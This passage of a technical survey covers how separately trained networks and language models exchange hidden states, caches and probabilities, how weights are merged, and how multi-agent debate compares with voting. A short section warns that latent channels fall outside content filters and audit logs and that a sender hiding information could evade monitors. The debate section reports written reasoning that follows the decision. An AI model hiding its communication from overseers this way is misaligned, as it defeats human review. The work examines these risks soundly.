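Bagheri recommends defining the sending point by its role in the computation rather than by its layer number, which can mislead. The state after the second block is finished in a two-block network but only halfway through the computation in a four-block network. When Bagheri kept the old layer number in a four-block network, the network could not continue reliably even from its own transplanted states. Average recovery fell to 0.685, and the worst case was 0.190.

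Training adds a label loss to the usual task loss to give messages the required meaning. Suppose the specification treats the four numbers of a message as scores for m = 0, 1, 2 and 3. A network that sends (2, 0, 0, 0) when m is 0 gives the correct value a softmax probability of 0.71, so its label loss is 0.34. Another network that sends (0, 2, 0, 0) for the same value could do its own task just as well, but its label loss would be 2.34, so training pushes it towards the common convention.

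In one experiment, eight tiny networks, each with 2,816 parameters, learned to look up the value that belonged to a key. Four trained on the task alone, and four also trained on shared labels for their messages. Running alone, all eight answered every question correctly. After transplants between different networks in the same group, those trained with shared labels were right 100% of the time. Those trained without them were right 35.65% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four classes. With so few networks, the 95% interval for the gap is wide, from 28 to 100 percentage points. The labelled group also had more supervision, so the comparison doesn't show that labels are the only way to get this result.

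A common format does very little by itself. In a related experiment, Bagheri kept the four-number message but removed the label loss. Recovery was 0.246 with the correct message and 0.251 with a corrupted one. Dalmia and colleagues' translation systems failed in the same way when trained without the CTC loss.

Fitting an adapter afterwards worked about as well as publishing labels in advance. The advantage of the right message over a corrupted one was 0.966 with a trained adapter for each pair and 0.968 with the published interface. But publishing lets a later network join without anyone having access to the existing ones. On dSprites, ten networks trained later exchanged messages with ten earlier ones in both directions, with recovery above 0.998.

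### What the specification leaves out

Bagheri also tested whether agreement spreads to information that the specification doesn't mention. Each message had to store four independent factors with four possible values each, and the specification covered three of them. The sender sent the message before the receiver was told which factor to report, so a network needed all four to do its own task.

| | Factors in the specification | Factor left out |
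|---|---|---|
| Transplant between networks | 95.3% | 25.6% |
| Probe trained on one network, used on another | 100% | 25.3% |
| Probe trained and used on the same network | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Every network stored the fourth factor, but each stored it differently, and transfer of that factor was no better than guessing. It did not help that the networks used the same format and agreed on the other three factors.

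A message's published meaning can also leave out something the receiver uses. In another experiment, messages stored four facts as four rows of 16 numbers, and a fixed decoder defined their published content. Bagheri randomised the part of each message that this decoder ignores. The decoded content changed by less than 0.00001, but the receivers' average squared error rose from 0.0085 to 0.0266. Swapping the same part between natural messages about the same fact did no harm. The receivers had apparently come to depend on this part looking as it does in ordinary messages, which the specification did not require. An analyst who read only the decoded content would have missed the reason for the extra errors.

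### Uneven swaps between vision networks

Bagheri repeated the exchange with photographs from CIFAR-100, using four ResNet and four ConvNeXt vision networks. The scores below are based on squared error, and higher is better.

| Receiver | Message from a ResNet | Message from a ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.388 (its own) | 0.473 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.361 | 0.485 (its own) |

A ConvNeXt lost a quarter of its score when it used a ResNet's message, while a ResNet did better with a ConvNeXt's message than with its own. This pattern held for all 16 pairs in each direction. The scores depend mostly on the sender, which suggests that ConvNeXts produce better messages. However, Bagheri points out that the experiment can't separate the sender's quality from the receiver's sensitivity.

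In a different group of 20 vision networks, exchange in both directions had met a standard fixed in advance, with an average shortfall of about 0.02 against a limit of 0.03. That standard compared each result with a calculated reference, not with the receiver's normal performance. An engineer replacing a part needs the comparison with normal performance, because a message can be usable and still make the system worse.

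### Six systems on one base model

People decided what the messages should mean in Bagheri's experiments, whereas Marincat (2026), in *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, studied messages that systems developed during training. Each system is a relay of four cells that share a frozen language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a small trained add-on. A cell reads one instruction, updates a running number between 0 and 16, and passes the result on as two 896-dimensional vectors. If the number is 5 and the instruction is to double it and add 9, the next message must encode 19 mod 17 = 2.

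All six systems used the same frozen base model, so only their added parts were trained separately. Within each system, exchanging two messages with the same running number preserved 94% to 100% of the answers. Marincat then transplanted messages between systems in all 30 directions. A direction passed only if at least 90% of the answers were right in every test condition.

| Sender and receiver | Directions | Result without an adapter |
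|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights, first pair | 2 | 100% in every condition |
| Same starting weights, second pair | 2 | Lowest scores of 87.5% and 75% |
| Different starting weights | 26 | All failed |

The two systems in each same-start pair trained on examples in different orders. One pair was still fully compatible, but the other was only partly compatible. Sharing a base model was not enough to make any of the pairs with different starts compatible.

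Marincat next fitted adapters for the 26 failing directions. He trained them on messages for nine of the 17 numbers and tested them on the other eight, where guessing would be right 5.9% of the time.

| Adapter | Average accuracy on the eight new numbers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1% |
| Rotation | 35.6% |
| Linear map | 19.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.3% |

On the nine numbers used for fitting, the rotations were 99.8% accurate, even at relay positions they had not been fitted to. Their failure on new numbers suggests that each code is partly like an arbitrary word list, where knowing how nine words translate doesn't reveal how the other eight do. The codes must still share some structure, because 35.6% is well above guessing. The more flexible adapters did worse, probably because they had more freedom to memorise the nine examples. Marincat notes that the results don't rule out a working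 adapter, and one fitted to all 17 numbers might succeed.

Reusing an interface can also reduce accuracy. In a seventh system, every cell could read all the instructions, and its messages made sense only within the example that produced them. Marincat retrained this system on a new set of instructions for 5,000 steps. It reached 16.9% accuracy when it started from its old communication parts, and 85.7% when those parts started from scratch.

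Bagheri and Marincat are independent researchers who each worked alone, and both studies are small. Most of Bagheri's networks are tiny and solve artificial tasks. Marincat's finding about starting weights is based on only two sets of starting weights, each with two training orders, and the evidence of a harmful interface comes from a single case.

### CALM: cross-attention between two language models

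Work on larger models mostly relies on trained connections. *LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta and colleagues, January 2024) introduced CALM, which connects two frozen language models from Google's PaLM2 family. The models differ in size, so they can't share all their weights. At every fourth layer of the smaller model, a trained matrix converts the hidden states to the larger model's width. Trained attention heads then take their queries from the larger model's hidden states and their keys and values from the converted states. Their output is added to the larger model's residual stream.

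One test clearly required both models. The smaller model had memorised 25,000 pairs of a short string and a number, and the larger model could do arithmetic. If three strings stand for 10, 22 and 24, the system has to add the first two numbers and subtract the third to get 8.

| Task | Smaller model | Larger model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace strings with their numbers | 98.1% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
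| Arithmetic with numbers | 4.2% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Arithmetic with strings | 0.7% | 0.0% | 84.3% |

The connection's training examples covered only a fifth of the strings, so the numbers for the rest had to come from the smaller model. The larger model may not have done all of the arithmetic, though. The combined system did better on strings than on the same kind of sum written in numbers, so the connection had probably learned some arithmetic too.

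On some practical tasks, part of the improvement didn't depend on the smaller model's knowledge. In a test of completing Python code, the larger model scored 16.4% alone and 22.5% when connected to a smaller model trained on code. When the smaller model had random weights, the score was still 20.1%, which is three-fifths of the gain. The trained connection has its own parameters, which can learn about code from its training examples. The specialised model mattered more in other tests. On a second coding test, the random model gave no gain. The connection improved translation into English from 175 of 192 languages with the specialised model, and from 43 with the random one.

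### Passing caches and hidden states

A transformer avoids recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens by storing them in a key-value cache, which contains much of what the model has computed about a text. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a module to convert one model's cache and merge it into another's. The paper reports higher accuracy and better efficiency than when the models exchange text.

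CacheFuse, from *Think Before You Speak* (2026), needs no training. It takes a weighted average of the two models' caches, such as 0.7 times one plus 0.3 times the other. The caches must have the same dimensions, and the experiments used Qwen3 models of different sizes with the same tokeniser. The averaged cache sometimes gave better results than either model alone. Averaging two imperfect estimates can cancel some of their errors, so this doesn't prove that each model supplied something the other lacked. Averaging makes sense only if the models already use similar coordinates, so the method may not work between unrelated model families.

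Other methods pass on hidden states. Ramesh and Li introduced the simplest in 2025. It combines the sender's state for its last token with the receiver's at the same middle layer, for example by adding them. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) reports that this method needs no training and improved accuracy by up to 27% over communicating in text.

Interlat, from *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), puts the sender's last-layer states into the receiver's input in place of word vectors, between two marker tokens. A small trained adapter rescales and processes these states. The survey classifies Interlat as training-free when both agents use the same model, but the Interlat paper describes the adapter as trained.

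*StateBridge* (2026) describes a method that calculates a rotation from the sender's states to the receiver's, with no gradient training. In tests with Qwen3-4B, the method averaged 82.4% on five benchmarks. Replacing the rotation with an unrestricted linear map lowered the average to 74.9%, with the largest drops in writing code. The linear map reproduced individual states closely but distorted the distances between them, which a rotation preserves. Rotations also did best on new numbers in Marincat's experiment.

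### A common space for several models

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) introduces the Universal Activation Bus, which gives each model one linear encoder into a common space of 3,072 numbers and one linear decoder out of it. Ten models therefore need ten pairs, whereas a separate adapter for every direction between them would require 90 adapters. The researchers trained the pairs and two small shared networks but left the language models frozen. A new model can join by training only its own pair. For OLMo-2-7B, 10,000 matched text positions were enough to match its encoded states to the right text 99.6% of the time.

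To test whether one model could continue from another's state, Kim and colleagues took the sender's state for the last token, halfway through its layers, and translated it into the receiver's format. The receiver's upper layers then predicted the next token. These predictions matched the receiver's own in 72% to 88% of cases, while the original models agreed with each other in 59% to 67%. The receiver also determined some of the content. For example, when Qwen continued from a Llama state, it produced "I am Qwen".

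The receiver didn't need the sender's knowledge for this test, because it had already processed the same text and kept its own states for the other tokens. Only the last token's state came from the sender. Replacing that translated state with one from an unrelated text could show how much it contributed.

The bus also covers fewer models than its name suggests. Before training it, Kim and colleagues tested how well a linear map could match the states of nine candidate models to Llama's. Four scored at least 98.6%. The researchers left out the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, which scored at most 4.7%.

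| Method | What researchers trained | Did the evidence require both models' knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | Conversion matrices and cross-attention | Yes, for arithmetic with strings |
| Cache-to-cache | A module that converts and merges caches | Unclear from overall task scores |
| CacheFuse | Nothing | Unclear, though the mixture can beat both models |
| Interlat | An adapter in the receiver | Unclear from overall task scores |
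| StateBridge | Nothing, it calculates a rotation | Unclear from benchmark averages |
| Universal Activation Bus | An adapter pair per model and two shared networks | No, the receiver had processed the same text |

### Transfer between different architectures

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) removed the shared text. He trained a small network to translate one model's state for a question into another model's format, then inserted the result into the second model while it processed only the prompt "Answer:". The transfer counted as a success if the generated text was closer to the original question than to 19 others, as measured by the second model. As a control, he inserted the state for a different question.

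| Sender and receiver | Translated state matches the right question | Success in generated text | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The translations into Mistral were as accurate as those into Phi-3, but they had no measurable effect on what Mistral wrote. Translation accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of whether the receiving network can use the translated state. The one positive result is modest, with 7 successes in 30 trials and a corrected p-value of 0.047.

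Even the successful transfers mostly conveyed a topic rather than a question the receiver could answer. For example, when Phi-3 received the state for a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, it wrote about how many legs animals have.

### Replacing the message with one from another question

A hidden-state message may improve a model's performance for reasons other than its content. The message also takes up space in the receiver's context and may change how long or in what style the receiver reasons. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (July 2026) separated these effects by replacing each message with one that the same sender had produced for a different question of similar length. Any improvement that remains after this replacement can't come from information about the question being answered.

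They applied the test to LatentMAS, a method in which a model reasons in hidden states and then passes on its key-value cache. This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with sending no message.

| Model and benchmark | Total change | Remains with another question's message | Depends on the right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
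| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |

In the first row, more than half of the 15-point gain didn't depend on the message being about the right problem. The remaining 6.67 points are weak evidence of real communication, because the experiment used only 60 problems and one random seed, and the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points. In the third row, by contrast, the message's content did help, but the total change was near zero because the harm from receiving any message at all cancelled out the benefit.

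Useful content can also come from the receiver itself. Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write a message to itself with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, the receiver scored 2 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, which could be due to chance. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, it scored 10 points higher with the sender's message, with an interval from 2.5 to 20.

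The sender and receiver in this audit almost certainly had the same weights. The paper doesn't say so explicitly, but it names only one model for each experiment, and the receiver uses the sender's cache without any translation. The 6.67 points therefore don't show what separately trained models could achieve, because those models would also have to overcome mismatched coordinates.

Zhang and Emu's review of earlier work lists no test of this kind for cache-to-cache transfer or Interlat. The random helper model in the CALM experiments served a similar purpose, and it also accounted for more than half of the gain in one test. The improvements reported for the newer methods are therefore evidence that connecting the models helps, but only tentative evidence that one model has used what another worked out.

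### Speed against a readable record

When two language models communicate in text, the sender generates its message token by token, and the receiver processes it again from the start. Passing on a cache or hidden states can avoid some of this work. CacheFuse, for instance, substantially shortens the wait for the receiver's first token.

A hidden state can also hold far more information than a token. A choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens carries about 17 bits, while a state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits. The receiver may not use all of that capacity. Zhang and Emu cite work in which compressed caches matched or outperformed full ones on several benchmarks. Sending a hidden state takes more bandwidth than sending a token, so the saving is in computation and waiting time.

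The main drawback is that no readable message remains. Cárdenas Piepereit warns that operators who adopt such channels for speed would also put the exchange out of reach of content filters and audit logs, even if they didn't intend to. A person can read and search text and notice a strange instruction in it, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the computation behind its answer. He limits the warning to what he demonstrated, a weak effect in one of three pairs of small models.

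Translating hidden states back into words may recover some of the record. Kim and colleagues sent states from several models through their bus to an interpreter trained to describe the states of Qwen2.5-7B. From the descriptions alone, a classifier placed 85% to 94% of texts in the correct one of nine categories, compared with 95% for Qwen2.5-7B's own states. For OLMo, however, it recognised only 6% of the texts in the sentiment category. The descriptions are good enough to flag a subject for review, but they are much less reliable as a transcript because they sometimes changed names and details.

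A translation can also leave out the part of a message that matters. In Bagheri's experiment with randomised messages, the decoded content barely changed while the receivers' errors tripled. Bagheri did not test messages designed to mislead a decoder. A sender under pressure to hide information could be harder to monitor than any of the networks in these studies.

For work that someone may need to check later, the gains measured so far seem too small and uncertain to justify giving up text. Hidden-state messages are easier to justify inside a single product where waiting time matters and people already check the final output. An engineer could have the sender write a text summary as well, but that would take back some of the time saved, and the receiver would still act on the hidden states, not the summary.

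## Can separately trained networks be brought to one conclusion?

Passing a hidden state from one network to another is useful when each has information the other lacks. It doesn't resolve disagreements between them, and even agreement is hard to interpret.

Suppose red and blue objects are equally common, and two models each give an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1, that an object is red. If the models used different photographs and make errors independently, their odds multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If both used the same photograph in the same way, the second model adds no information and the combined probability stays at 80%.

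The two cases produce the same pair of numbers, so no formula that uses only those numbers can distinguish them. The possible range is wider than 80% to 94%. Suppose each model answers only "red" or "blue" and is right 80% of the time for objects of either colour. When both answer "red", the probability that the object is red can be anything from 75% to 100%. It is 100% if the models never err on the same blue object, and 75% if they always err on the same blue objects but never on the same red one.

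### One model at 80%, one at 20%

Model A might give red a probability of 80% while model B gives it 20%. If the photographs are independent evidence, the right answer depends on which photographs each model received.

| Model A saw | Model B saw | Probability of red from all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | Photo 2 | 50% |
| Photo 1 | Photos 1 and 2 | 20% |
| Photos 1 and 2 | Photo 2 | 80% |

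In the second row, photo 1 favours red by 4 to 1, so photo 2 must favour blue by 16 to 1 to bring model B down to 20%. Model B's answer already takes into account everything model A was given, so it should stand. If both models were given only photo 1, at least one of them produced the wrong probability for it, and the two numbers aren't enough to tell which.

### Averaging and multiplying probabilities

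Statisticians call a rule for combining probabilities a pool. A linear pool averages the probabilities, and a logarithmic pool multiplies them and rescales the results so they add to 1. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines both pools with adjustable weights. The table uses equal weights for averaging and full weight for each model when multiplying.

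| Model A | Model B | Average | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 90% | 0% | 45% | 0% |

According to *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), averaging gives a compromise, while multiplying increases confidence when sources agree. In the third row, model B has no evidence either way, so multiplying correctly leaves model A's answer unchanged, while averaging weakens it. The danger of multiplying, shown in the last row, is that one mistaken zero overrides every other model.

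A method that multiplies the models' probabilities must also count the prior only once. Suppose a fifth of objects are red, and two models each have separate evidence that raises the probability of red to 50%. Each piece of evidence then favours red by 4 to 1. Together they turn prior odds of 1 to 4 into 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%, although each model alone gave only 50%.

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) proves that if a language model gives many estimates of the same quantity with independent errors, multiplying their probability distributions is exactly right, but if the estimates share a bias, the combined distribution narrows around a wrong value. For example, if each estimate has a standard deviation of 1 and is 0.5 too high, combining 100 of them gives a stated standard deviation of 0.1, which puts the true value five standard deviations away. Repeated answers from one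 model share its systematic errors, so asking it again is a poor substitute for new evidence.

*Split the Labor* (2026) adds the sources' log odds but discounts sources that depend on each other. If two models each assign a conclusion 80% probability, a discount factor of 1 gives a combined probability of 94%, 0.75 gives 89% and 0.5 gives 80%. Choosing the right factor requires knowing how often the sources make the same errors, which their current answers don't show.

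### Gates that choose between frozen models

A gate is a small network that works like the router in a mixture of experts, except that it chooses between complete, frozen models. In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) define the combined probability of a text x as

p(x) = Σ gₖ(x) pₖ(x), summed over all models k

where the gate's weights gₖ(x) add up to 1. During training, an adversary keeps shifting the mixture of data sources towards those on which the gate does worst. The aim is a gate that works for any mixture, so nobody has to guess in advance what users will send.

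One test used two contradictory rules for counting through 100 symbols. The first model learned to count up (7, 8, 9) and the second to count down (7, 6, 5). The gate did better on every mixture of the two rules than single networks trained on equal amounts of both. When either rule made up about 30% to 70% of the mixture, the gate also outperformed a larger network trained on the exact test mixture. When nearly all the data followed one rule, the larger network did better.

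The gate recognised which rule applied to each sequence. It did not decide which rule was correct, because each was correct for its own sequences. The direction of the count makes the right rule easy to recognise, except when a sequence has only one number so far. After a single 7, the next number could be 8 or 6. The single networks were also tiny, with one layer and hidden states of 16 or 20 numbers, so a bigger one might have learned to detect the direction.

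Cortes and colleagues then used Wikipedia, computer code and educational web pages. Three models with about 1.6 billion parameters each, joined by a gate with 2.5 million parameters, reached a loss of 4.734 nats per token, compared with 4.829 for a single model with 4.9 billion parameters. In a smaller version, with about 20 million parameters in total, the gated system had the lower loss on all seven test mixtures, by 0.10 to 0.18 nats.

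These gains are consistent, but a loss of 4.7 nats means the correct token typically gets a probability below 1%. That is weak for models of this size, and longer training might change the comparison. The paper's theoretical argument for gates is less convincing than its experiments, because it compares a single model's average error on each source with the gated system's error on the mixture of sources. The lower limit it derives for that average error applies to any probability distribution, including the gated system's.

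### Why networks need aligning before a merge

A gated system has to keep all its models. Weight merging instead averages the weights of two parent networks into one network, which takes no more compute to run than either parent.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually fails if they started from different random weights, because their neurons are in different orders. Suppose network A's first neuron holds the colour c, its second holds the shape s, and its output layer reads the first. Network B has these neurons in the opposite order, and its output layer reads the second. Both networks report every colour correctly. After averaging, each neuron holds (c + s)/2, and the output layer adds half of each, giving (c + s)/2. For a red ball, with c = 1 and s = −1, the result is 0, which is neither colour. If an engineer swaps B's neurons before averaging, the two networks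 match and the merged network reports colours correctly.

A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders. Networks fine-tuned from one base model mostly avoid this problem because each neuron begins with the same role in every copy. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) call this shared start the most important factor in successful merging. Their survey also gives a limit on the damage:

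loss of the average − average of the parents' losses ≤ (C/8) × (distance between the parents' weights)²

where C is the greatest curvature of the loss. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, and halving the distance between the parents reduces the limit to a quarter. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, treats merging networks with different starting weights and merging descendants of one base model as separate problems that need separate methods.

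### Merging at a billion parameters

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if every weighted average of their weights also has a low loss. The loss barrier measures how far they are from meeting this condition. It is the highest loss along the line between their weights, minus the average of the two networks' losses.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, reduced this barrier in language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They reorder attention heads and MLP neurons, rotate the residual stream, and make matching changes inside each head, all without changing what either parent computes. They then train the rotations and other continuous changes in both parents to lower the loss along the line between their weights.

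| Pair of models | Barrier without alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo 7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The two Pythia models in each pair learned from nearly the same text, since one dataset was a deduplicated copy of the other. The Hugging Face models learned from two different collections. At the worst point between the OLMo models, the merged network gave the correct token between a fifth and a quarter of the probability that the original models typically gave it, so size alone doesn't guarantee an easy merge.

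Even the low barriers overstate the success. Li and Shen trained the alignment on Wikipedia articles and measured the barrier on other articles from the same collection. A blend of 90% of one Pythia 6.9B model and 10% of the other predicted this text better than either model alone, which suggests that the alignment also adapted the blends to Wikipedia. The merged Pythia 1B lost much of its ability on other tasks.

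| Test | Parent | Plain average | Aligned average | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 83.9% | 35.5% | 64.4% | 25% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 56.7% | 29.1% | 37.2% | about 25% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 71.0% | 54.4% | 56.4% | 50% |

### What a merged network answers when its parents disagree

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide image classifiers merge well without any reordering. In these networks, each parent's weights barely respond to the other parent's hidden states, so the two computations run side by side. At layer ℓ, the averaged network produces roughly

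(1/2)^ℓ × (output of parent A + output of parent B)

The final scores are therefore the sum of the parents' scores, scaled down by a constant that doesn't affect which label wins.

Adding scores before a softmax is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a merge of this kind acts as a logarithmic pool. Suppose parent A scores "cat" 3 and "dog" 1, while parent B scores "cat" 0 and "dog" 4. The sums are 3 and 5, so the merged network outputs "dog". When the parents disagree in this way, the merged output matches the parent with the larger margin, whether or not that parent's confidence is justified.

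In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) look for an order of neurons that keeps the two computations separate in narrower networks. They also merged two classifiers trained on different data. One learned five of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, and the other learned the remaining five using the same five output labels. The merged network classified 83.25% of images from all ten kinds correctly, compared with 79.51% for averaging the two classifiers' scores directly.

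Every image in this test was unfamiliar to one parent, so the parents must often have disagreed, and the better-informed parent's answer usually prevailed. But the result is the accuracy over all images, not just those on which the parents disagreed. It also provides little evidence about what happens when both parents are familiar with a subject but give opposite answers.

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that merging failed between models that had learned directly conflicting conventions, but not between models that had merely diverged. If one toy network outputs 1 for red and another outputs −1, their output weights can cancel, and the merged network outputs nothing. By contrast, merged specialist language models outperformed all the models they were made from.

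Papers on merging also use the phrase "knowledge conflict", which *CAT Merging* (2025) defines as the rise in one task's loss after someone adds the weight changes learned for another task. Two models can conflict in this sense even if they give the same answer to every factual question. *Will it Merge?* (2026) found that facts the base model had already learned better were more likely to survive a merge. Merging may therefore lose a newly learned fact even if that fact is correct.

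### Joining experts trained on separate data

Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo avoid averaging the experts' specialised parts. Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta introduced Branch-Train-MiX in 2024. It works in three steps:

1. Engineers copy one language model several times and train each copy separately on a different subject, such as mathematics or code.
2. They place the copies' MLPs side by side as the experts in a mixture of experts, and average the other weights, including those of the attention layers.
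3. They train the combined model, including its new routers, on data from all the subjects.

The copies share their architecture, vocabulary and starting weights, so averaging their attention layers is reasonable. The last step also requires access to data from every subject.

FlexOlmo, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, is for organisations that can't pool their data. Each receives the same public model and trains a new expert beside a frozen copy of the public expert. The attention layers are also frozen, so every new expert learns to work with the same frozen components. Each organisation also supplies the router's row for its expert, and training of that row starts from a numerical summary of the organisation's documents. Engineers can then combine the experts without further training, and remove one later if its owner withdraws.

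Both methods train the experts separately from a shared starting point. Neither has a special step for handling experts that contradict each other. If two experts push the residual stream in opposite directions with equal router weights, their contributions cancel. FlexOlmo's router initially favours the expert whose documents most resemble the input, but that expert isn't necessarily right.

### Debate against a vote

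Language models can also exchange their reasons in text. In a typical debate, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and explanations, and revise their own over a few rounds. Debate uses extra computation, so a fair comparison is with agents that use the same amount but work alone and then vote.

A vote works well when the voters' errors are independent. If three voters are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 65% of the time, and with 11 voters it is right about 75% of the time. If all the voters make the same errors, the majority is still right only 60% of the time.

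*Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that voting can turn a small advantage for the right answer into a large one. It models debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. If the agents give the correct answer an average probability of 60%, the model predicts that the average will still be 60% after another round. Individual agents change their answers, but the expected gains and losses cancel.

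In a rival theory, Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat a majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains that the two results rest on different assumptions. Hu and colleagues assume, among other things, that a correct answer is present at the start. Experimental results also depend on the conditions. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites work that compared methods using equal amounts of computation and found that the best method depended on how much was available.

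In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates between three copies of the same model on 2,400 questions about knowledge, morals and safety. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's.

On multiple-choice questions with a known answer, debate beat an equal-compute vote by about one percentage point for two of the three models. The gain for the third was smaller and could be due to chance. The share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer was also 3.1 to 7.4 points higher than in the control condition.

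### Changes in both directions

Debate can change many answers while raising accuracy only slightly. If it corrects 12 answers out of 100 but turns 11 correct answers wrong, accuracy rises by one percentage point.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tried to stop agents from changing right answers to wrong ones by telling them they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. This didn't significantly reduce such changes, and in many cases they became more common. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a controlled study of logical reasoning, found that agents that began in a correct majority were right more than 97% of the time, but a wrong majority made agents less likely to correct their errors.

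Following the majority can improve the agents' average score without improving the group's decision. Suppose three agents split two to one on each of ten questions, and the majority is right on six. If every agent then adopts the majority's answer, the average score rises from about 5.3 to 6 out of ten, but the majority is still right on the same six questions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
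| Average accuracy of the agents | 53% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 60% | 60% |
| Questions with full agreement | 0 | 10 |
| Unanimous wrong answers | 0 | 4 |

The agents now agree on everything and score better on average, but the group's decisions are exactly as good as before. The agreement is also misleading, because an observer might count three matching answers as three pieces of evidence. Batra and colleagues found that in longer debates the three agents were together worth close to one independent voter, while agents that worked alone stayed considerably more independent.

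### Do the agents respond to reasons?

To resolve a disagreement through reasons, an agent would have to change its answer because another agent's argument is sound. To see what changes an agent's answer, Batra and colleagues separated each message into its answer and its reasoning. The reasoning generally had more influence than the answer, though the pattern differed between models. This shows that agents do more than count votes, but a persuasive bad argument could have the same influence.

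The same text also had a different effect when the researchers presented it as the agent's own earlier response instead of another agent's. A stated record of accuracy influenced agents more than professional status did. Relying on such a record is sensible if it is true, but it also lets an agent settle a dispute without examining the argument.

Batra and colleagues also stopped agents just after they had read the messages and made them answer immediately. In cases where Qwen later changed its answer in a debate, the forced answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% in the control condition. Qwen's written explanation therefore often came after the decision. This doesn't prove that Qwen ignored the argument, because a transformer can process an argument as it reads. A clearer test would be to plant an error in an otherwise convincing argument and check whether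 agents reject the argument.

The three agents in each debate had identical weights, so they probably shared more errors than separately trained models would. Different models might bring more independent evidence to a debate, especially if their training data also differed.

### Two hidden states that disagree

The networks in these debates exchange text, while gates combine output probabilities and merging combines weights. None of these experiments gave one network two hidden states that supported opposite conclusions and tested whether it reached the better-supported one, so they are not direct evidence that networks can resolve such a conflict internally.

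A message that contains only a conclusion would not be enough to settle a disagreement. If two of Bagheri's four-score messages were (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), adding them would give (2, 2, 0, 0), a tie between the first two values that nothing in the messages could break.

A better format would list each piece of evidence separately. Model A would send "photo 1 favours red by 4 to 1", and model B would send the same, plus "photo 2 favours blue by 16 to 1". A receiver that counts each photograph once would get the right answer, a 20% chance of red. If the models gave different odds for photo 1, the receiver could at least trace the disagreement to that photograph, and a person could look at it.
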